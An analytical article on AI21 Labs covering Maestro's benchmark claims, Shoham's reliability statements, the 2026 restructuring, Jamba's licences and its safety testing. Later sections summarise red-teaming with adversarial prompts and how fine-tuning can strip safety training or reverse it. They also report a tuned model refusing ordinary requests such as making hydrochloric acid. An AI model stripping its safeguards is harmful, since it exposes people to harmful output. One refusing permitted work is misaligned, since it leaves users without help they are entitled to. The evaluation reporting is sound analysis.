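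AI21 launched Maestro on 10 March 2025. Maestro plans a series of steps and compares several ways of carrying them out, whereas MRKL sends a request to a suitable module. Maestro also works with other companies' models. Globes' *AI21 launches Maestro planning and orchestration system* also described it as a new business model, closer to selling software subscriptions than to making models.

Users of Maestro enter a task and its requirements separately. For example, the task might be to summarise a contract, and the requirements might be a limit of 300 words and a clause number for every claim. Maestro plans possible approaches, then produces several candidate answers in parallel. It scores each against the requirements, improves the promising ones and drops the rest, within a set budget. It logs the steps so that people can inspect them. Ordinary code can count the words with certainty, but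 judging whether a clause supports a claim requires interpretation, and a language model that does this can make mistakes.

AI21's published results come from its own tests. According to Learn Prompting, Maestro raised GPT-4o's score on the instruction-following test IFEval from about 85% to 91.9%. On FRAMES, whose questions require facts from several documents, Maestro scored 75%, against 69% for OpenAI's Assistants API and 59% for another common method. SiliconANGLE's *AI21 debuts Maestro AI planning and orchestration system* (2025) reported accuracy gains of "up to 50%" and accuracy above 95% for reasoning models such as o3-mini.

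"Up to 50%" is hard to interpret because GPT-4o's improvement on IFEval can be stated as 6.9 percentage points, an 8% relative gain, or 46% fewer errors. IFEval also suits Maestro particularly well, because software can verify the instructions in IFEval, such as a minimum word count. FRAMES is closer to the research that businesses want done, and Maestro still got one in four of its questions wrong. All these figures are averages, so to measure reliability as Shoham uses the word, AI21 would also have to report how often Maestro gets the same task right on every attempt.

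### "Almost zero errors"

Three weeks after the launch, Shoham told Globes (*Yoav Shoham*, 30 March 2025) that a business product that is brilliant 95% of the time and talks nonsense the other 5% is "dead". The interviewers asked whether Jamba ever made mistakes. "We're talking about almost zero errors," he replied, adding that AI21 had seen almost nothing bizarre at the organisations using it. He gave the digital bank One Zero as an example. Later in the interview, he said that models would always be inaccurate to some degree.

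The two statements are compatible if "almost zero" describes the bank's whole customer-service system, including its data sources and checks, or if Shoham was counting only bizarre answers. But the question was about the model, and he didn't give the number of errors, the sample or a definition of an error. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 answers, a tester needs about 3,000 correct answers in a row.

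The claim about errors can't be literally true, because in AI21's own results Jamba 1.5 Large failed about a fifth of both IFEval and the knowledge test MMLU. The interviewers also pointed out that Jamba was not near the top of public rankings such as Hugging Face's. Shoham answered that business customers care little about these rankings. His point is fair, since the rankings measure average performance on general tests, but it provides no evidence for the claim about errors.

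### The evidence since the article

Models improved greatly after the Fortune article, and the evidence no longer fits Shoham's view of reasoning models. By late 2026, agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. If each step had an independent 5% chance of ruining the result, a 100-step job would succeed 0.6% of the time. Agents that complete such jobs must make far fewer errors per step or notice and correct their own mistakes, and Shoham expected such correction to require a separate system.

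Results in mathematics support the same conclusion. In July 2025, five months after the article, experimental reasoning models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which was enough for a gold medal and goes well beyond "musing". Other systems, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, write their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. These systems illustrate Shoham's recommendation, because a model that fails in 999 of 1,000 attempts is good enough when a dependable checker can pick out the success, though few business tasks have a checker like Lean.

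None of this shows that the models are consistent, and Shoham's complaint is about their inconsistency. An agent that finishes a day's work on one attempt may fail at the same task on the next, and only repeated trials can show how often it fails.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures a model's "hallucination rate" by taking the questions it did not answer correctly and finding the share on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Developers can lower this rate by training a model to decline when it is unsure, even though the model still produces text by drawing from a probability distribution. The randomness that Shoham blames therefore does not by itself determine the rate.

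So Shoham's practical advice has held up better than his reason for it. Checks help with whatever errors a model still makes, but developers can also lower the error rate by improving the model itself. The large companies also now sell the combination he recommended. He told Calcalist that ChatGPT already has a system behind it that chooses between models and tools.

### Shoham and Hinton on danger

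Shoham told Globes that his biggest concern was not that AI is too smart "but that it's too dumb". Asked in the same interview about Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network pioneer who left Google in 2023 to warn about AI's dangers, Shoham said he respected Hinton but disagreed. He argued that nobody knows whether machines can compete with human intelligence, and that it was "a stretch" to go from there to predicting the end of humanity. In 2026 he told Calcalist that the utopian and apocalyptic forecasts both ignore AI's limitations.

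However, a system can be both capable and unreliable, which may be worse than being either alone. If it misunderstands an instruction, a strong system with access to a company's accounts can do much more damage than a weak one before anyone notices. Shoham's own comparison in the Calcalist interview, to a brilliant employee who can destroy the company "with a wave of his hand", describes this case. In the Globes interview, he said he was most frightened by AI's ability to imitate people's voices and faces, a danger that grows as the technology improves. His argument is a good reason to doubt forecasts that assume flawless machines, but not to dismiss warnings about powerful machines that fail.

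### The restructuring of May 2026

By then AI21 was looking for a buyer or an investor. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia could acquire LLM startup AI21 Labs for $3B* (2025) cited a Calcalist report that Nvidia was in advanced talks to buy AI21 for $2 billion to $3 billion. Goshen told employees that both companies had denied the report, but that AI21 was talking to several parties. Talks with the cloud company Nebius in 2026 ended without a purchase.

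On 18 May 2026 AI21 announced that it would lay off about 110 of its 180 employees, stop selling language models on their own and concentrate on Maestro. The company had concluded that models alone did not bring in enough sustainable revenue, according to *AI21 cuts more than 60% of its workforce in major strategic overhaul* in CTech, Calcalist's English-language edition. AI21 also announced Maestro contracts worth tens of millions of dollars, with customers including Nebius.

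Reports differ on what happened to Jamba. CTech's *After AI21 layoffs, Nebius emerges as home for remaining engineers* reported that AI21 would stop developing the models. Globes' *Shashua’s AI21 Labs laying off 60% of employees* said that the remaining staff would keep improving the algorithms of the company's language models. Both could be true if AI21 releases no new versions of Jamba but keeps adapting models for use in Maestro.

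CTech cited sources who said that Nebius was paying tens of millions of dollars for AI21's engineers, many of whom would move to Nebius's offices. AI21 denied that it had been sold and called the deal a commercial partnership. In the same article, CTech reported that AI21's annual revenue had been under $50 million for several years, compared with annualised rates of about $400 million for Mistral and $200 million for Cohere, another company that sells models to businesses. Those rivals' sales suggest that AI21's difficulties came partly from its own competitive position, and not simply from a lack of demand for language models.

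Maestro's purpose has also shifted since 2025, when AI21 presented it mainly as a way to make answers correct. By May 2026, according to Globes, Maestro predicted how much different combinations of models, tools and checks would cost and how likely they were to succeed, then ran simulations to find the best one. Plushcap's *June 2026 Summaries* (2026), an automated digest of company blogs, reports that AI21 was promoting a router that sends each task to the most cost-effective model.

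Orbach reported on 7 July that Shashua had told AI21 he was leaving the company and its board. He now devotes most of his time to Mobileye, the robotics company Mentee and doubleAI, an AI company he co-founded in late 2023. Shoham and Goshen stayed. In November they spoke to Gilad (2026), in *עברנו חמישה שלבי אבל בשעה* ("We went through five stages of grief in an hour"), about the "healthy" parting from Shashua, their mistakes and a new product that Nvidia has embraced. By Gilad's count, AI21 had changed its business focus four times.

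## Openness: what AI21 released and under which licences

When AI21 stopped selling language models on their own in May 2026, anyone who had downloaded a Jamba model could go on running it. Customers who used the models through a cloud service could do so only until the provider withdrew them. What users can still do without AI21 depends on how open each model is, and "open" can describe quite different arrangements:

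| Arrangement | Can users run the model themselves? | Can any company use it commercially? | Must the developer share training code and details of the data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid access | No | For a fee | No |
| Open weights, restricted licence | Yes | No | No |
| Open weights, permissive licence | Yes | Yes | No |
| Open-source AI | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published its definition of open-source AI in October 2024. To meet it, developers must share the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. They don't always have to share the data itself.

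AI21 offered Jurassic only as paid access. All the Jamba models below have open weights, but AI21 has changed the licence twice.

| Model | Released | Licence |
|---|---|---|
| Jamba v0.1 | March 2024 | Apache 2.0 |
| Jamba 1.5 Mini and Large | August 2024 | Jamba Open Model License |
| Jamba 1.6 Mini and Large | March 2025 | Jamba Open Model License |
| Jamba 1.7 Mini and Large | July 2025 | Jamba Open Model License |
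| Jamba Reasoning 3B | October 2025 | Apache 2.0 |
| Jamba2 Mini and 3B | January 2026 | Apache 2.0 |

AI21 has released its biggest model, the 398-billion-parameter Jamba Large, only under the restricted licence. Its documentation lists version 1.7 as the current Large, and Jamba2 has no model of that size. Descriptions of the licences can be misleading. On the download page for Jamba 1.5, AI21 calls its own licence "permissive", a word that normally describes licences such as Apache 2.0. SiliconANGLE's *A121 Labs’ Jamba Reasoning 3B is a powerful tiny model* (2025) described Jamba as a family of open-source models under Apache 2.0, although the three previous versions had the restricted licence.

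### What Apache 2.0 permits

Apache 2.0 is a standard software licence. Anyone, including AI21's competitors, may use, change, copy and sell the model without paying, regardless of their revenue. People who pass it on must include the licence, keep the notices and mark the files they have changed. Users get no warranty and no right to AI21's trademarks, and they lose their patent licence if they sue anyone claiming that the model infringes a patent. The copyright licence is perpetual and irrevocable, so AI21 cannot withdraw it from people who keep to these terms.

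### The Jamba Open Model License

The main restriction in AI21 Labs' *Jamba Open Model License Agreement* (2024) is that companies with annual revenue above $50 million may not use the model for commercial advantage, even in their internal operations. The limit applies to all of a company's revenue, whether or not Jamba helped to earn it, plus the revenue of affiliated companies. Non-commercial research is free for organisations of any size. AI21 marketed Jamba to finance, healthcare and retail businesses. Many of these earn far more than $50 million, so they remained potential paying customers.

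Users may modify and distribute Jamba, but they must impose the same terms on whoever receives it, keep AI21's copyright notice and state what they changed. If they use Jamba to train or improve another model and distribute that model, they must begin its name with "Jamba". AI21 claims no ownership of the text Jamba generates, but it treats a model trained on that text as a derivative of Jamba.

Users must also obey the law and AI21's acceptable use policy. The licence does not cover government bodies, which have to request their own, and residents of countries under a US embargo may not use the model.

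AI21 can end the licence if a user breaks any of its terms. The licence ends automatically if a user sues anyone over a claim that Jamba infringes the user's intellectual property. The user must then erase every copy, including fine-tuned versions. AI21 calls the licence "revocable" but doesn't make clear whether it could revoke the licence of someone who has kept to the terms. AI21 nevertheless tells customers in its documentation that Jamba is "a model that's fully yours".

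### Three cases

Suppose a start-up with $30 million in revenue builds its product on Jamba Large 1.7, and a corporation with $2 billion in revenue buys it. The two companies are now affiliates, which puts the start-up over the revenue limit with no grace period. If it goes on selling the product, its licence ends and it must erase its fine-tuned model, even though it owns that model under the licence. It needs either a commercial agreement with AI21 or a different model. Jamba2 Mini is free for companies of any size, but it is much smaller.

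In a second case, a firm with $2 million in revenue fine-tunes Jamba 1.5 Mini to read insurance claims and sells a copy to an insurer with $5 billion in revenue. The firm must impose AI21's terms on the insurer, and those terms forbid the insurer from using the model commercially. The same would apply if the firm kept the weights and sold only a service, because the rule covers any product or service that uses any part of Jamba. Read literally, the licence lets a small firm build on Jamba for free but not sell the result to a large customer unless AI21 agrees.

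The third case is a user who still depends on Jamba now that AI21 has stopped selling models. AI21 had already retired its own hosted Jamba 1.5 in May 2025, less than nine months after the release, and AWS's *Jamba 1.5 Mini* gives 26 November 2026 as the end date for that model on Amazon's cloud. People who have the weights of an Apache 2.0 model need nothing further from AI21. Users of versions 1.5 to 1.7 who are under the licence's revenue limit can also carry on, but AI21 may transfer the agreement to another company without telling them, so a future buyer of AI21 could enforce it. A firm that outgrows the limit has to negotiate with AI21, which no longer sells models.

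### Why AI21 released Jamba, and what it kept

Lieber and colleagues called it "somewhat unusual" to release a new architecture under Apache 2.0. They released Jamba this way because they felt it warranted "further study, experimentation, and optimization by the community". This reason is plausible, since AI21 stood to gain if others adapted their software to Jamba. The change log in AI21 Labs' *Jamba-v0.1* (2024) shows that help came quickly. On 28 March 2024, a developer with the username winglian submitted a fix that let people fine-tune a compressed copy of the model, which takes less memory. AI21 later shared code of its own by adding ExpertsInt8 to vLLM, a widely used program for running language models.

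AI21 did not release its training data or training software. Lieber and colleagues described the data only as text from the web, books and code, and the software as in-house and proprietary. For Jamba 1.5, AI21 explained how it generated artificial examples for fine-tuning, but did not publish the examples or the exact mixture of data.

Lieber and colleagues also planned to release checkpoints (saved weights) from the smaller models they had trained to compare designs. Other researchers could have used these to test AI21's explanations, such as the role of the "induction heads". AI21 does not appear to have released the checkpoints. The first ten of the 17 models that AI21 lists on Hugging Face are all finished models or compressed copies of them.

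### Shoham's standard, applied to Jamba

In his February 2025 Fortune article, Shoham wrote that "open source" was "an inaccurate term", because a model is less useful without its training code and data. He was discussing DeepSeek's R1, but the same is true of Jamba. For Jamba2 Mini, the European Open Source AI Index, a database of what AI developers publish, lists the weights and the Apache 2.0 licence, but no training data, training code or research paper. AI21 announced the model in a blog post, and its model card lacked details such as the training settings. The first Jamba had a more permissive licence than version 1.5, and its paper gave far more detail than AI21 published about Jamba2.

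No Jamba model is open source by Shoham's standard or the OSI's, but AI21 calls Jamba2 "open source". Two months after Shoham's article, AI21's chief AI policy officer, Shanen Boettcher (2025), also applied the term to Jamba 1.5 in *Jamba 1.5a*, although large companies could not use that model freely.

A company can also disclose a lot about a model without releasing its weights. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on 100 indicators, such as whether they disclose how much data they used. AI21's score rose from 25 in October 2023 to 75 in May 2024, the second highest overall, as AI21 Labs announced. But Stanford CRFM gave that score for Jurassic-2, whose weights AI21 never released. Even so, the Jamba 1.5 paper cites the ranking as evidence of AI21's accountability.

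In the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, AI21 scored 66, against an average of 41, and came third of 13 companies, behind IBM and Writer. The score was for Jamba 1.6, and AI21 submitted its own report on the model. The compilers had changed the indicators and made several stricter, so the drop from 75 does not necessarily mean that AI21 disclosed less. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, AI21 rose from second-to-last in 2023 to first among the six companies scored in every edition. Meta, known for releasing the weights of its Llama models, fell from first to last.

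### From no safeguards to 60 tenets

The first Jamba was a base model, trained to continue text but not to follow instructions or refuse harmful requests. Lieber and colleagues warned against using it in production or with end users without further adaptation, and AI21 advised users to add guardrails in its *Model Card for Jamba*. The Apache 2.0 licence does not require users to follow this advice. AI21 kept the version with safety features, Jamba Instruct, as a commercial product.

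For Jamba 1.5, AI21 wrote 60 "tenets", short rules about which requests the model should reject, such as those for racist content or for text that makes the model appear human. It grouped them under four of the five AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and applied the fifth, accountability, to itself. The Jamba 1.5 paper promised the full list, which AI21 published in *Building a Code of Conduct for Enterprise AI*. That list has only 59 entries, and the sixtieth, on support for illegal activity, appears in the results.

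AI21 described the testing on the OECD's website, in *Trustworthy AI for the enterprise*. Haize Labs, an AI safety company, produced 1,000 prompts per tenet designed to make the model break it. A language model then scored each response from 1 (no violation) to 10 (extreme violation). AI21 set one target for the model alone and a stricter one for the model with a system message, an instruction that the software adds to every request.

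| Average score (lower is better) | Model alone | With system message |
|---|---|---|
| AI21's target | 6.00 | 5.00 |
| Jamba 1.5 Mini | 5.45 | 5.07 |
| Jamba 1.5 Large | 5.91 | 5.06 |

Both models met the first target and narrowly missed the second. These targets are undemanding, since an average of 5 could mean that half the responses scored 1 and the other half 9. Large averaged 8.0 on its worst tenet. AI21 accepted slightly riskier scores in some cases to protect the models' performance on the knowledge test MMLU.

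According to the article on the OECD's website, the process continued until no response scored above 5. That cannot be true of the released models, because their averages are above 5.

### What AI21 can control after release

In 2022, AI21 joined OpenAI and Cohere in recommending safeguards for language models. OpenAI's *Joint recommendation for language model deployment* lists rate limits, content filters, application approval and monitoring. A developer can impose these only on a model that runs on servers it controls. When AI21 hosts a model this way, it can also suspend customers who break its rules.

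Before it releases weights, AI21 can choose the training data, add safety training and test the result. Afterwards, it can withhold the next version and sue people who break the licence, but it cannot see what people ask the model, fix faults in their copies or take those copies back. AI21 required contact details to download Jamba 1.5, but this does not identify anyone who gets a copy from someone else. Users can also leave out the system message or remove the safety training by fine-tuning.

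Outside groups can modify Jamba 1.5 Mini because its weights are public. Boettcher describes how Enkrypt AI, a safety company, fine-tuned the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Enkrypt used a general collection of more than 50,000 prompts and another 690 aimed at Jamba's weaknesses. On Enkrypt's tests, the model's score for harmful output fell from 61.67 to 14.44, while OpenAI's GPT-4o mini scored 39.44. Jamba's result on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, barely changed.

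The new model also refused, fully or partly, 10.2% of the requests in the chat test Arena-Hard, up from 3%. One refused request asked how to make hydrochloric acid, which is ordinary chemistry. Enkrypt both trained and tested the model, so an independent test might find a smaller improvement. Someone who swaps the preferred and rejected answers can also use the same method to train the model to comply with harmful requests.

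### Should AI21 have released the weights?

Because AI21 released Jamba, a bank or hospital can run it on its own machines without sending confidential data to another company. Researchers can study the model, safety firms can improve it, and users can keep it when AI21 changes its business. Withholding it would have prevented little misuse, because people could already download models about as capable, such as Mixtral and Llama 3.1 70B.

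The case against open release is that AI21 cannot undo it. Fraud, spam and harassment require fluent text more than exceptional ability, and Jamba writes fluently. Jamba2 3B is efficient enough to run on a phone, where no provider can monitor it, so misuse is harder to detect. On Enkrypt's test of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics, the original Jamba 1.5 Mini had the worst score of six models, 14 against 8 for GPT-4o mini. However, a model that readily discusses these topics may still know too little to help anyone build a weapon.

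On balance, the case for releasing a model of Jamba's capability is stronger than the case against. It rests on the fact that people could already download comparable models, so it would not justify releasing a model much more capable than those. It also does not excuse weak safety training, because many users will run a model as they downloaded it.
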